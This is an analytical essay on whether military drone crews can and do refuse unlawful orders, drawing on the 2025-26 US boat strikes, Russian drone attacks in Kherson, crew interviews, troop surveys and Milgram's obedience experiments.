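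The military keeps secret which aircraft and weapons it uses in the strikes. According to Isacson and Walsh, the New York Times concluded from the videos that both armed drones, such as the Reaper, and crewed aircraft, such as the AC-130J gunship, had carried out strikes. In late 2025 an administration official told the Washington Post that unmanned aircraft had carried out most of them. Drone crews have therefore probably fired in many of the attacks, but outsiders cannot tell which ones.

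### The two survivors of the first attack

The first missile on 2 September left two men alive, clinging to the wreckage. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the military's most secretive special operations units, ordered another strike, which killed them. The Washington Post revealed this in November 2025 and reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody on board. Hegseth denied it, and Bradley told members of Congress that he had received no such order. Hegseth said he had watched the first strike live but had left for another meeting before the second.

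Members of Congress who saw the video disagreed about what it showed. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, thought the men were trying to right a boat loaded with drugs so they could carry on. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, saw two people in obvious distress with no means of going anywhere.

This order gave a crew the strongest grounds for refusing of any known from this campaign. It closely matched the Law of War Manual's example, firing on shipwrecked people. Roughly 40 minutes passed between the two strikes, far longer than the two minutes that some crews have, and the men's condition was visible on the screen. But a commander can change how a crew interprets what it sees. A crew told that the men were radioing for another boat to collect the cargo might have seen two smugglers still at work. The public does not know what the crew heard, whether anybody on the radio objected, or whether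 the people who fired had doubts.

### The government's case and its critics

The Trump administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug-trafficking groups it has designated terrorist organisations. In an armed conflict, a force may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, even when they pose no immediate danger. The administration also relies on self-defence and on the president's powers as commander-in-chief. Justice Department lawyers set out the argument in a secret memo. Isacson and Walsh date it to 5 September 2025, three days after the first attack, though the Washington Post reported the lawyers had been working on it over the summer.

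Under US law, a president who sends troops into "hostilities" without the approval of Congress must normally end their involvement within 60 days. The administration says the boat strikes are not hostilities because the aircraft fire from too far away for the people on the boats to endanger Americans. Drones thus help the government avoid a vote in Congress. JURIST's *UN experts demand an end to unlawful killings by the US* (2026) says the Defense Department conceded in a March 2026 report to Congress that legislators had not authorised the use of force. Roza's *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* (2026) reports that Hegseth was still calling the strikes lawful in November 2026, after calls for his impeachment.

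Ben Saul, a law professor and the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, rejects the claim that the United States is at war with the cartels. A state can be in an armed conflict with a private group only if the group is organised like a military and the fighting is intense. In *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations* (2026), Saul found that neither condition was met, because the cartels had used no military violence against the United States. Without an armed conflict, peacetime rules apply, and state agents may kill only as a last resort to stop an imminent threat to life. Trump has said that drugs kill 300,000 Americans a year. Saul replies that such deaths are too remote to count as imminent, since they depend on what dealers and users do after the cargo lands.

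The law of the sea also requires force to be escalated gradually. A patrol must first signal the boat to stop and then fire across its bows. It may use greater force only after further warnings, and must try to spare lives. The US Coast Guard has long worked this way. Isacson and Walsh quote two retired officers who wrote that the service had stopped more than 1,000 vessels "without deliberate loss of life". Secretary of State Marco Rubio did not dispute that the United States could intercept the boats, but argued that seizures fail to deter the cartels, which accept the loss of some cargo, and that "what will stop them is when you blow them up".

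In September 2026 Saul went further in a briefing note on 68 attacks and 223 deaths, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the attacks were crimes against humanity of murder. He also called on the United States to prosecute those responsible, according to *UN Report Finds US Boat Strikes Violate International Law* (Zhang, 2026). Raw Story's *Trump admin rocked as UN human terror expert alleges 'crimes against humanity'* (2026) reports that, according to the note, US forces left survivors to die despite knowing their location. Some news outlets said that Saul had found war crimes, but that would contradict his argument, because war crimes can occur only in an armed conflict.

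Saul's findings do not bind an American court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial requires. On the public evidence, though, he has the better argument. The government has not shown that any of the groups attacked the United States with military force, and it has kept its fullest legal reasoning secret.

### Why a strong legal objection may not help the crew

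The main objection to the boat strikes concerns whether the United States is at war with the people who own the boats and their cargo. A sensor operator can see a boat, its engines and perhaps some packages under a tarpaulin, but cannot tell from the video whether such a war exists. More hours of watching might have helped in Kabul, but would not help here. The crew must either accept the government's answer or dispute it based on their own view of international law.

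This makes it hard to call the orders manifestly unlawful. In November 2025, Franklin Rosenblatt, a former Army lawyer whose institute runs the Orders Project, said he did not think the public facts supported that description (Nawaz, Sagalyn and colleagues, *Military personnel seek legal advice on whether Trump-ordered missions are lawful*). He was speaking two weeks before the news about the two survivors, and he also saw many open questions about the legal basis. That same month, UN experts urged officers to refuse orders that manifestly violate the law and could lead to extrajudicial executions (UN human rights office, OHCHR, 2025). Their advice did not settle whether a pilot who had been told that government lawyers approved the strikes would recognise the violation.

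Saul's note of September 2026 has made it harder for a crew to claim that they had no reason to doubt an order's legality, but refusing is still risky. Crew members who know that a UN expert considers an order illegal still do not know that it is illegal when the Justice Department maintains the opposite. A pilot who refused and faced a court-martial might not get a ruling on whether the campaign was legal. Michael New, an Army medic, refused in 1995 to wear UN insignia for a deployment to Macedonia. The military courts upheld his conviction and treated the legality of the deployment as a political question that was not for them to decide.

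The Justice Department has tried to reassure troops who obey, telling Nawaz and her colleagues that the orders were lawful and that those who followed them were "not subject to prosecution". Rosenblatt warned that relying fully on this promise would be a mistake, because it could not prevent a prosecution by a US state or a foreign country. A future administration might also take a different view. *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (Maurer, 2026) discusses how to decide whom to prosecute. Even with these limits, the promise reduces the legal risk that pilots expect from firing, but it does not protect a pilot who refuses.

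Wes Bryant, the former strike controller who defended the military's strike cells in 2022, says that people have more opportunity to object than this suggests. He told Campbell (2026), in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*, that anyone involved in a deliberate strike can raise a hand and say that it is wrong. But he also said that a door gunner may know almost nothing about the operation except that the targets are drug traffickers. A Reaper crew probably know more, since they may have followed the boat for hours. However, according to Isacson and Walsh, even defence officials reportedly do not know the identities of many of the people they kill.

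### The people who asked for advice

Some service members raised their doubts with groups outside the military. *U.S. military members fear personal legal blowback tied to boat strikes*, a late-2025 NPR report carried by WBHM, quotes two people who had heard from them. Rosenblatt said that the Orders Project had received "a lot more calls" in the three months since the strikes began, including calls from at least one drone pilot. He would not say how many. Steve Woolford works at Quaker House in North Carolina, which helps run the GI Rights Hotline, a confidential advice service for the armed forces. He had heard from two people who were very concerned about their own part in the campaign. Both feared punishment and had moral objections to killing outside the laws of war.

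Rosenblatt described many of the callers as staff officers with legal, intelligence or targeting expertise. Most of the callers were not the people who fire. The staff officers have to state formally whether they agree with a plan, by writing "concur" or "nonconcur". Some of those who objected told him that their superiors were pressing them to change their answer, and that political appointees wanted to be able to claim that everyone in the military who had reviewed the strikes had approved them.

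The officers could object in writing days before anybody fired, and evidently some did. Their superiors could have noted the objections and gone ahead, so the pressure to withdraw them suggests that a recorded "nonconcur" has negative consequences for whoever overrides it. A drone crew's objection leaves no comparable document. When the crew receive the target, they may be told that every reviewer agreed, but not that one of them did so under pressure.

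The calls cannot show how common such doubts are. Nobody outside the military knows how many people work on the strikes, and people who phone a legal helpline are almost certainly more worried than average. The most frightened may not phone, because the work is classified. Rosenblatt noticed that more officers than enlisted troops called. He thought that lower-ranking troops tend to trust that the right people have already checked an order. If so, a sensor operator is less likely to call than a pilot, and not calling may reflect trust rather than agreement with the strikes.

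By August 2026, according to *Troops fighting against Iran and alleged drug smugglers*, groups that help people leave the military as conscientious objectors had reported a large increase in concerns about the boat strikes and the strikes on Iran. Leaving this way requires a formal application, and it removes one person from future missions without stopping the missions themselves.

None of these accounts identifies an operator who refused to fire on a boat, but outsiders cannot tell from this silence whether crews agree with the campaign, are too afraid to object, or have refused privately. For example, a Reaper pilot who had fired on three boats and said nothing in public might think that smugglers are fair targets, or he might have doubts but assume that the lawyers have dealt with them. He might have refused a fourth attack in a classified control room and now be flying surveillance over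 another continent, or he might have quietly swapped a shift. He might also be afraid of losing his pension.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the force. If transfer requests rose more in the squadrons that fly these missions than in similar squadrons, that would suggest some crews were avoiding the work. The hotline calls show that some of the people involved fear prosecution and career damage, but they show this mainly for planners and for only one known drone pilot.

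### The admiral who left

A far more senior officer, Admiral Alvin Holsey, may also have objected to the strikes. He led Southern Command when they began. In October 2025, less than a year into a post that usually lasts about three, he announced that he would retire, and he left in December. The New York Times and other outlets reported that he had raised concerns about the strikes and had clashed with Hegseth. A Pentagon spokesman denied that Holsey had expressed any hesitation about the mission, and Holsey did not publicly give the strikes as his reason for retiring. NBC News reported that his command's senior lawyer had objected to the strikes before they started.

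The official announcements are consistent with Holsey having stood apart from the campaign. Isacson and Walsh count 63 announced attacks, all attributed to Trump, Hegseth or Donovan and none to Holsey. This is weak evidence, because the president and the defence secretary may have wanted the credit in the early months. If Holsey did object, that did not prevent the strikes. Donovan, who took over the command in 2026, had directed nearly half of the announced attacks by July.

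*When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that military leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. The argument applies more strongly to a sensor operator, who would not draw public attention by leaving, as a general or admiral can.

### The lawmakers' video

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies published a video addressed to people still serving. They included Senators Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA officer. The six told service members that they could and must refuse illegal orders, which was broadly correct as a summary of the law. But they did not mention the boat strikes or any other specific order, so a pilot unsure whether the strikes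 were lawful learned nothing new from the video.

Two days later Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death". The Defense Department opened a review of Kelly, the only one of the six still subject to military law, because he was a military retiree. In January 2026 Hegseth censured him and began proceedings to reduce his retirement rank and, with it, his pension. The following month, a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers. A federal judge, Richard Leon, also temporarily blocked the action against Kelly, finding that it probably violated his right to free speech. Hegseth said the government would appeal.

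Kelly had a Senate seat, his own lawyers and the free-speech rights of a retired officer. Serving drone crews have much narrower speech rights, so Leon's ruling gives them little protection. They may instead remember that the president mentioned the death penalty in response to a restatement of the law, and be less willing to refuse an order. The dispute could also have made some troops more willing to refuse, since it kept the duty to do so in the news for weeks and may have led them to think about it for the first time. Calls to the Orders Project do not show which effect was larger, because they began rising before the video appeared.

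### Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

The US government publishes videos of its boat strikes and defends the orders. Russia has never acknowledged an order to attack civilians in Kherson, so investigators have had to infer from the attacks whether one existed. Ukrainian troops retook the city in November 2022, and Russian forces withdrew across the Dnipro river. Their small drones can reach the city's streets from the far bank within minutes.

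The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reported on these attacks in May and October 2025. For the May report, investigators interviewed more than 90 residents and studied over 300 videos and 600 posts on Telegram, a messaging service where Russian channels share the drone footage. By October they had interviewed 226 people for a report that also covered other abuses, and had examined more than 500 videos. When possible, they confirmed where a video was filmed by matching buildings and roads to maps and satellite images. This method is good for establishing what a drone did and whom it hit, but it reveals much less about what the operator had been told, because the investigators had no access to Russian units.

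In May the commission counted almost 150 civilians killed since July 2024, in Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the river. In October it extended its findings to parts of Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv provinces, a stretch of over 300 kilometres, and counted about 200 killed and 2,000 injured. Drones chased people who were walking, cycling or riding in minibuses, and dropped explosives on them. They also hit ambulances and fire crews.

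The commission concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity and that they were deliberate, since the operators could watch their victims through live cameras. It also concluded that the operators belonged to units under a centralised command, largely because units along the whole stretch of river attacked the same kinds of targets with the same methods for more than a year. This takes planning and a steady supply of drones. Telegram channels published the footage, often with warnings to residents to leave. The commission saw this as evidence of a coordinated policy to drive people out, and thousands did leave.

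Such a pattern could also develop without detailed orders. Operators may copy attacks on cars after seeing videos of them win praise, and units in the same army share training and equipment. Copying might explain the similar methods, but it hardly explains why commanders kept supplying drones while the videos circulated in public. At the least, the commanders tolerated the attacks. There is therefore strong evidence of a common policy, but much weaker evidence that an officer ordered a particular operator to kill a particular cyclist.

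Russia denies that it targets civilians. It does not recognise the commission and has not answered its questions. Russian officials accuse Ukraine of similar drone attacks on civilians in occupied territory. The commission investigated these accusations but could not reach a conclusion, partly because Russia did not give it access or answer its questions.

If a commander ordered an operator to steer a drone at a woman on a bicycle, the order was about as plainly illegal as an order can be, and the operator did not need a lawyer's opinion on whether a war existed to recognize that. The Kherson operators therefore had a clearer duty to refuse than most of the American crews who fired on boats. They may also have had more to fear, since a Russian commander can send a drone operator into an infantry assault. This happened to Lysakovsky and Gritsai, though their case does not show what happens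 to an operator who spares a cyclist.

The videos do not show how many operators tried to avoid these attacks, because Telegram channels post footage of drones hitting targets such as minibuses, not of flights in which the operator turned away and blamed jamming. Jamming is so common on this front that a commander might well believe that excuse if nobody else was watching the drone's video feed. The channels' mocking captions show that some people enjoyed the killings, but the people who wrote them may not have flown the drones. Operators who have deserted or been captured could say what their orders were and whether anyone in their unit refused. Their accounts would also need checking, because a man accused of murdering civilians has a strong motive to say that he was ordered to do it and was afraid to refuse.

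## What drone crews and other troops report about refusing

Drone crews work in classified rooms, so outsiders know about refusals to fire mainly from the crews' own accounts. These appear in a few books, interviews with reporters, and a large study that a serving officer carried out inside the US Air Force. Researchers have also asked American troops in general whether they would disobey an illegal order.

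### A farmer and a sniper team

Peter Lee, an academic and former RAF chaplain, interviewed British Reaper crews for his book *Reaper Force* and watched a strike from inside a ground control station. *Inside Britain’s Reaper Force* (Chapa, 2018) describes two of Lee's cases in which a crew and the ground force disagreed about whether to fire.

In one case that Josh described, an armed man came out of a compound as friendly troops approached. The Taliban had been attacking troops in that area for several days, with some success, but the pilot concluded that the man was a farmer who happened to be there, and would not fire. The JTAC told him over the radio, "Brothers are going to die because of you," but the pilot still refused.

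The pilot had not disobeyed anyone. Chapa, also a US Air Force pilot, compares clearance and consent to the two keys in a nuclear missile silo, which are both needed for a launch. The JTAC had no order to enforce, so he tried to make the pilot feel responsible for the soldiers' lives. That may be harder to resist than a threat of punishment, because the JTAC could have been right, and the soldiers would have suffered for the pilot's mistake if the man had opened fire.

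The pilot withheld that shot and seems to have prevented the strike, though Chapa does not report whether another aircraft or the soldiers went after the man later. Josh was certain that the man was not a Taliban fighter, but Chapa mentions no evidence that settled the question.

In the other case, a Reaper crew watched an enemy sniper team leave a building, shoot at friendly troops through a hole in a stone wall, and go back inside. Under the British rules, the crew had to see the men do something hostile before they could get clearance, and their identification of the men as hostile lapsed each time the men went indoors. The snipers kept repeating this too quickly for the crew to get clearance. The crew practically begged the ground commander to let them fire, but he kept to the rules. A British soldier was shot and evacuated by helicopter. The pilot called it the closest he had come in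 his career "to pulling a trigger without a clearance".

The pilot who spared the farmer and the commander who held back the crew each used a veto, but the commander's veto is stronger. If a pilot will not fire, the commander can ask for another aircraft or wait for the next crew, while a pilot who is denied clearance cannot seek it from another commander.

Lee's book cannot show how often crews withhold fire. Chapa warns that Lee asked people for their most memorable experiences, and a shift on which the pilot and the JTAC agreed would not have been worth telling. The book also covers a 2011 strike on a vehicle that a Reaper crew believed was full of explosives but was in fact full of women and children. That crew had the same power to withhold fire as the pilot in the farmer's case, but they had no doubts about the target.

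### A pilot who stopped firing and an analyst who felt trapped

The New York Times reported in 2022 that James Klein, a US Reaper pilot, had refused to fire any more missiles and that the Air Force had moved him to a noncombat role. He was refusing all strikes, not just one against a particular target. No strike is known to have been stopped because of him, and other pilots could take over his shifts. His removal ended his own part in the killing but probably had little effect on the people the drones were watching.

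Bennet Miller never refused. Philipps (2025), in *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a ‘Moral Injury’ Risk, Experts Say*, reports that Miller was an Air Force intelligence analyst who worked on drone strikes during the first Trump administration. His team followed an Afghan man who, according to the customer, was a leading Taliban financier. They watched him eat with his family and play with his children. The customer ordered the strike one morning just after the man stepped outside. A week later, the financier's name was back on the strike list, and Miller realised they had killed the wrong person. He said similar mistakes happened twice more.

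Miller told Philipps that he felt trapped and unable to refuse work he believed was wrong. He became suicidal and was hospitalized in 2019, and the Air Force retired him on medical grounds. Refusing would probably not have saved any of the three people, because an analyst does not release the weapon and a commander can ask for a different analyst, as Talon Anvil did. Klein also ended up out of combat work, in his case because he refused.

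Brenner Fissell, a law professor who helps run the Orders Project, told Philipps that troops who refuse an order as illegal would probably face charges at once, which gives them a "huge incentive to just obey". The Air Force responded more mildly to Klein. But Klein had said that he would fire no more missiles, and a commander can more easily treat that as a personnel problem than a claim that a particular target is unlawful. Operators also cannot know beforehand which response they will get.

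Miller seems to think removal could have helped him. He said he hoped that if people working on the boat strikes raised concerns, someone would "pull them off the line to get help, rather than punish them". A squadron that did this would be treating its people decently, but it would still need someone to fly the mission.

Doubts may also come too late to affect the strike that caused them. Peter Kilner, a former infantry officer who taught ethics at the US Military Academy at West Point, said that troops often express few misgivings at the time and that guilt can set in long afterwards. Miller learned only a week after the first killing that it was the wrong man, so he could not have objected to that strike on this ground and could only have refused to trust the next name on the list.

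### What 111 crew members told Campo

Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo, who had flown the F-16, the Predator and the Reaper, interviewed US drone crews in about 2014 to find out how killing from a distance affects them. He included only pilots and sensor operators who had killed someone. The 60 pilots and 51 sensor operators he interviewed came from 13 squadrons and made up about 4 per cent of all Predator and Reaper crew members at the time. He interviewed them anonymously and one at a time, for 50 minutes on average, and took notes by hand because nearly all the squadrons banned recording devices.

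Among other things, Campo asked whether they had ever come close to firing but held back, and whether they had ever opted out of a shot or a mission.

| What Campo found | How many people | What happened to the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or refused a shot because something "did not feel right" | 22 | They believed they had prevented unintended deaths |
| Opted out to avoid killing | 4 | Not reported |
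| Disliked killing but would still do it | 4 | They kept flying strike missions |
| Lost their flying duties because of an aversion to killing, at one wing over four years | At least 10 | Not reported |

Of these findings, the 22 accounts of held fire matter most to the question of control. In each one, somebody had directed the crew to strike, but a crew member doubted the target's identity or noticed something wrong nearby, looked into it, and then recommended or demanded a different course of action. Campo did not ask everyone about this, but he writes that the 22 made up more than a third of those he did ask, so he asked at most 65 people. All 22 were still in drone squadrons when he met them, so holding back had not ended their careers.

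But "delayed or refused" would cover both a pilot who suggests waiting for a truck to pass and one who tells a colonel no. Campo does not separate such cases, so his figures do not show how many of the 22 held out after a superior had heard their doubts and still wanted the strike. He found the stories "remarkably similar", and the word "recommend" suggests that in many of them the people they spoke to were willing to listen.

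Nobody checked the interviewees' stories either. All 22 were convinced that following directions would almost certainly have caused unintended casualties. Some were probably right, but Campo had asked for missions that stuck in their minds, and people remember a good decision more readily than a refusal that let a bomber escape. No interviewee reported ever intentionally targeting civilians, so the study is evidence about doubtful strikes, not plainly criminal orders.

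Of the four who opted out to avoid killing, two told their leaders. The other two quietly arranged the flying schedule so that they would miss a mission on which killing was likely. Their commanders would have had trouble spotting this, since more than a third of the interviewees had at some time opted out of flying or of a strike mission, most often because shift work had exhausted them. A pilot who cannot face a strike can therefore say he is tired, and another pilot will fly the mission without the commander learning that anyone objected.

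Several interviewees recognized that problem. One said that if he did not shoot, somebody else would have to. Another did not enjoy shooting and handed the task to someone else when he could. In both accounts, the strike would still happen and only the person carrying it out would change.

Colleagues can punish reluctance as well. One crew member recalled flying with an experienced pilot who said at the start of the mission that he was "not a shooter". The crew member finished the flight but refused to fly with the pilot again, because he thought such people put ground troops in greater danger. Others said that a strike gave a person "street cred", or called those who had not fired "bus drivers". Most people did not talk like this, and only 28 per cent said they viewed colleagues who had killed differently from those who had not. Even so, such remarks give a newcomer who hears them a reason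 to fire that is unrelated to the target or the law.

The figure of ten or more removals came from the psychologist at the 432nd Wing in Nevada, not from the interviews. The removals confirm that the Air Force grounds some people who are averse to killing. They do not show whether those people asked to be grounded, whether any of them had refused a particular strike, or whether commanders meant the removal as help or as a penalty.

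Campo probably missed many of the people who refuse. He interviewed only people who had killed, which excluded anyone who had declined every shot. He probably also missed those whom the Air Force had already taken off flying duties. Some reluctant people never reach a combat squadron. Colonel Mark Hoehn, who ran training for new crews in New Mexico, told Campo that he warned trainees they were going to kill and gave them a chance to opt out. Campo also changed his questions partway through, after several people raised their aversion to killing without being asked, so he may have missed others who felt the same way in the earlier interviews.

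Rank may have affected the answers too. Squadron leaders arranged the visits, and in some squadrons they scheduled particular people to attend. The volunteers talked to a lieutenant colonel, whom most of them presumably had reason to impress. This could have led them to understate their reluctance. They could also have emphasised the times when they showed good professional judgement, which would inflate the 22.

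A few cases are enough to refute a well-known claim by Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who writes about the psychology of killing. He reported finding no instance of anyone refusing to kill from the greatest distances. Campo's interviewees were farther from their targets than anyone Grossman had studied, and some of them refused.

### An appeal to pilots to refuse

In 2015 a group of American veterans publicly urged drone pilots to refuse their missions. There is no public evidence that any pilot did so as a result. The appeal cannot have caused the removals that Campo counted, because the psychologist sent him the figure in January 2015 and it covered the previous four years.

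Any effect of the veterans' appeal would be hard to detect. A pilot who took their advice would have had good reason not to tell a commander, and might have claimed exhaustion or left the Air Force when his contract ended. The appeal probably did not cause a wave of open refusals, which would have been harder to hide because squadrons were already short of crews.

The appeal also asked pilots to walk away from all missions, whereas the farmer's pilot stayed on his mission and judged one target. A pilot who leaves can no longer make such judgments, and his replacement may be more eager to fire. But if enough pilots left together, the Air Force would have to fly fewer missions, which no pilot can achieve by withholding one shot.

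### Agreeing with the strike

People who take part in a killing they believe is wrong can suffer what the US Department of Veterans Affairs calls moral injury. It begins with intense guilt or shame and can lead to other psychological problems, including a higher risk of suicide. Philipps adds that the injury is worse when the person feels betrayed by a leader or an institution they believed in. Miller had relied on intelligence from other people, and it had been wrong three times.

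Blair and House (2017), in *Avengers in Wrath*, argue that crews suffer less if they can agree with the strike for their own reasons. Dave Blair flew gunships over Iraq and later Predators, and Karen House counselled drone crews in special operations units. They accept that people well above the crew authorise a strike, but say that a crew who know enough about the target and have time to think can judge the strike for themselves and "ratify" the order.

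Blair and House say that when a crew watch someone closely for days, they begin to see him as a person, and the thought of killing him becomes more painful. Learning more about him makes killing him harder if he is an ordinary soldier fighting for understandable reasons, but easier if he has murdered hostages, because the crew think of the people he would harm next. The crew's own health is most at risk between these two cases, when the camera shows a man with a family and nobody has explained why he must die. Blair and House call this position "Just Killing". They also warn that crews who go through too many strikes without a break may stop feeling much about any of them.

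Blair and House base this account on what they saw in the crews they worked with, and they give no figures. Campo tested part of the idea and found no appreciable difference in reaction between people who had tracked a target for a long time before killing him and people who had not. Both could be right if knowing the target makes some killings easier and others harder, because the effects would then cancel out in the average. Campo did not divide the targets by what the crews thought of them, so his data cannot be used to check this.

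His results support the view that mistakes do particular harm. He estimated that crew members were 7.2 times as likely to report a negative emotional reaction to a strike that killed or nearly killed unintended people as to their first strike. Sensor operators also reported negative thoughts about their first kill more often than pilots did. Sensor operators guide the missile onto the person but do not make the final decision to release it, and this lack of control may explain part of the difference. Age is another possible explanation, since the sensor operators were about three years younger on average.

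Blair and House want crews to have more information, training in moral reasoning, proper rest, and counsellors with security clearances. They do not describe what should happen when a crew think carefully about a strike and conclude that it is wrong, so their proposals leave open whether crews could refuse an order as well as agree with it.

Their remedy also depends on the information being true. Miller's team had been told that the man was a Taliban financier, and anyone who believed this had a reason to approve of the strike. The crew's agreement would have been sincere but mistaken, and would have protected them for a week. Crews get much of what they know about a target from the people who want to kill him. Blair's colleagues tried to describe enemy leaders and their crimes to the crews as honestly as possible. Such descriptions can help a pilot judge a strike, but they can also make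 it harder to notice that the man on the screen is someone else.

Open discussion makes objecting easier, so a crew who have spent hours talking about whether a target deserves to die are more likely to mention a doubt than a crew who have talked about other things. Blair once argued for a strike during a shouting match in an operations centre over whether the target was valid.

Blair and House also describe a pilot who waited for hours until a terrorist organiser had walked far enough from his child to be hit without hitting the child. The child survived, went back to the body, and began trying to put the pieces together. The pilot then asked for another crew to take over, and Blair and House mention no penalty. He asked after the strike, but if he had asked an hour earlier, the relief crew could have fired the missile instead.

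### Who talks to authors and reporters

According to Jevglevskaja and Galliott's *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, only a handful of crew members had told their stories publicly almost two decades after the first armed Predator mission. Security rules allow crews to discuss their work in detail only with people who have a clearance and a need to know. People who have spoken out have been publicly accused of disloyalty, and some who wrote books complained about how long government censors took. Many others have talked only anonymously.

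The few who do speak are unlikely to be typical. A reporter looking into the harm drone work causes will naturally find people like Miller, who fell ill and left. Most of the memoirs are by officers proud of their successful careers. Matt Martin, a retired lieutenant colonel, wrote that he was almost ashamed of the thrill he felt as he prepared to fire. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator with post-traumatic stress disorder, remembered his targets as "good daddies". Jevglevskaja and Galliott conclude that writers can find a quotation to support nearly any picture of drone crews, and warn against generalising from such quotations.

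Refusals that worked smoothly are probably the least likely to become public. If a pilot raised a doubt and the JTAC agreed not to strike, nobody was injured or punished, and nobody had much reason to contact a journalist. A pilot who refused and moved to a desk job may also stay quiet to protect his pension and clearance. The report that pilots refused some of Talon Anvil's targets came from officials who had worked with the cell, not from a pilot describing what happened after he refused.

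Because there are so few accounts, writers also keep citing the same ones. Jevglevskaja and Galliott use Campo's 22 cases and Lee's account of the farmer to argue that drone operators can show moral courage, and they quote Chapa's praise for the farmer's pilot. Such cases do disprove the claim that operators never need courage or never show it. But three sources that discuss the farmer still provide only one case. Chapa had himself warned that writers on drone crews were citing the same few pieces of evidence in circles.

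### What troops say in surveys

Surveys can reach troops who would not contact a reporter. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty US troops in June 2025, before the boat strikes began. UMass Amherst (2025) reported that 80 per cent understood their duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them.

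Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty* reports that 9 per cent said they would "obey any order", 9 per cent did not know and 2 per cent had no comment. The 80 per cent figure appears to include everyone who gave any other answer. It does not mean that 80 per cent promised to refuse a particular order.

US troops surveyed could say in their own words when they would disobey an order. Carpenter (2025) reports in *4 out of 5 US troops surveyed understand the duty to disobey* that about a quarter wrote about orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and 8 per cent about immoral ones. Carpenter and Santoso report in *Just follow orders or obey the law?* that just over 40 per cent gave specific examples, the most common being harming civilians, at 26 per cent.

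These answers are close to the legal rule, which requires troops to refuse orders that are obviously illegal. They are less useful for predicting what a drone crew would do, because "harming civilians" could mean firing at a child on purpose, which is a crime, or hitting a commander while a child is nearby, which may be lawful. A sensor operator who gave that answer might see no conflict when a general approves a strike that will probably kill one bystander. The survey also covered troops in general, most of whom will never aim a missile.

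Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, distinguishes between how troops answered and how they would act. In a column described in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, she wrote that whether they would actually disobey is "a murkier question".

In an earlier survey, in 2006, a US Army mental health team questioned more than 1,700 soldiers and Marines in Iraq on topics including battlefield ethics. Only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the Marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. These figures do not predict how many would disobey an order, because reporting a friend afterwards differs from refusing a superior beforehand. But many would not say they would act, even though the question described the victim as innocent and asked only for an opinion on a form.

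It is harder to refuse a real order than to choose refusal in a survey. Survey respondents are told that the order is illegal, whereas a commander will usually say that the lawyers have approved it. Respondents also risk nothing by their answer and have time to think about principles, while a crew member who refuses can lose a career and may have two minutes to decide. Troops also know which answer sounds honourable. Surveys could occasionally understate refusal, since someone who claims that they would obey any order might refuse after watching a family through the camera. Laboratory experiments on obedience avoid some of these problems by measuring what people do.

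A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly a large majority in a survey can shrink. Suppose 80 out of 100 operators would want to disobey an illegal order, half of them would recognise it as illegal when it came, and half of those would act. Only 20 would refuse. A Reaper needs both a pilot and a sensor operator, so if each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, at least one will refuse in 36 per cent of crews. But if the target stays put and the commander can wait for two more crews, someone in each of the three crews must refuse to stop the strike. The chance of that is 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36, or about 5 per cent.

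The calculation assumes that each person decides alone, which is unlikely. A second crew who hear that the first refused may look harder at the target and find it easier to refuse too. Or they may be told only that the first crew were tired, and not that they refused.

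## What experiments show about obedience, supervision and distance

Researchers studying obedience in a laboratory can change one condition at a time, but a Reaper strike combines distance, live supervision and divided work, so nobody can tell from the outcome which of them led the crew to fire.

Researchers cannot ask drone crews to fire at real people for an experiment. Volunteers in experiments can also usually leave and keep their pay, while a pilot who defies an order may face five years' confinement. The share of volunteers who obey is therefore a poor estimate of the share of crews who would. Comparing obedience across experimental conditions is more useful, provided the conditions resemble something in a crew's work.

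Psychologists define obedience more narrowly than soldiers do. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) describes it as feeling conflicted about a demand one perceives as immoral, and resolving that conflict by complying. The Predator crew at Uruzgan wanted the strike, so by that definition they were not obeying. The experiments are mainly relevant to operators who already have doubts.

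### Milgram's variations

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the best-known experiments on obedience between August 1961 and May 1962. Each participant played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" on pairs of words and punished every mistake with an electric shock. The shock machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but in most versions the participant could hear him cry out from the next room. If the participant hesitated, an experimenter sitting nearby told them to go on. Milgram counted participants as obedient if they reached 450 volts.

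Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results of Milgram's 23 variations against his handwritten records. They pooled the 21 variations in which reaching 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 per cent continued to 450 volts, but the share ranged from 2.5 to 92.5 per cent across variations. The table matches some of the variations to features of drone work.

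| Feature of drone work | What Milgram arranged | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| (Standard version) | Experimenter in the room, learner crying out next door | 25 of 40 |
| Supervision | Experimenter leaves and gives a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Supervision | Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Distance | Learner next door does not cry out | 26 of 40 |
| Distance | Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
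| Distance | Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Other crew members | Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Divided command | Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 |
| Divided tasks | Participant reads the words, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Clearance without an order | Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

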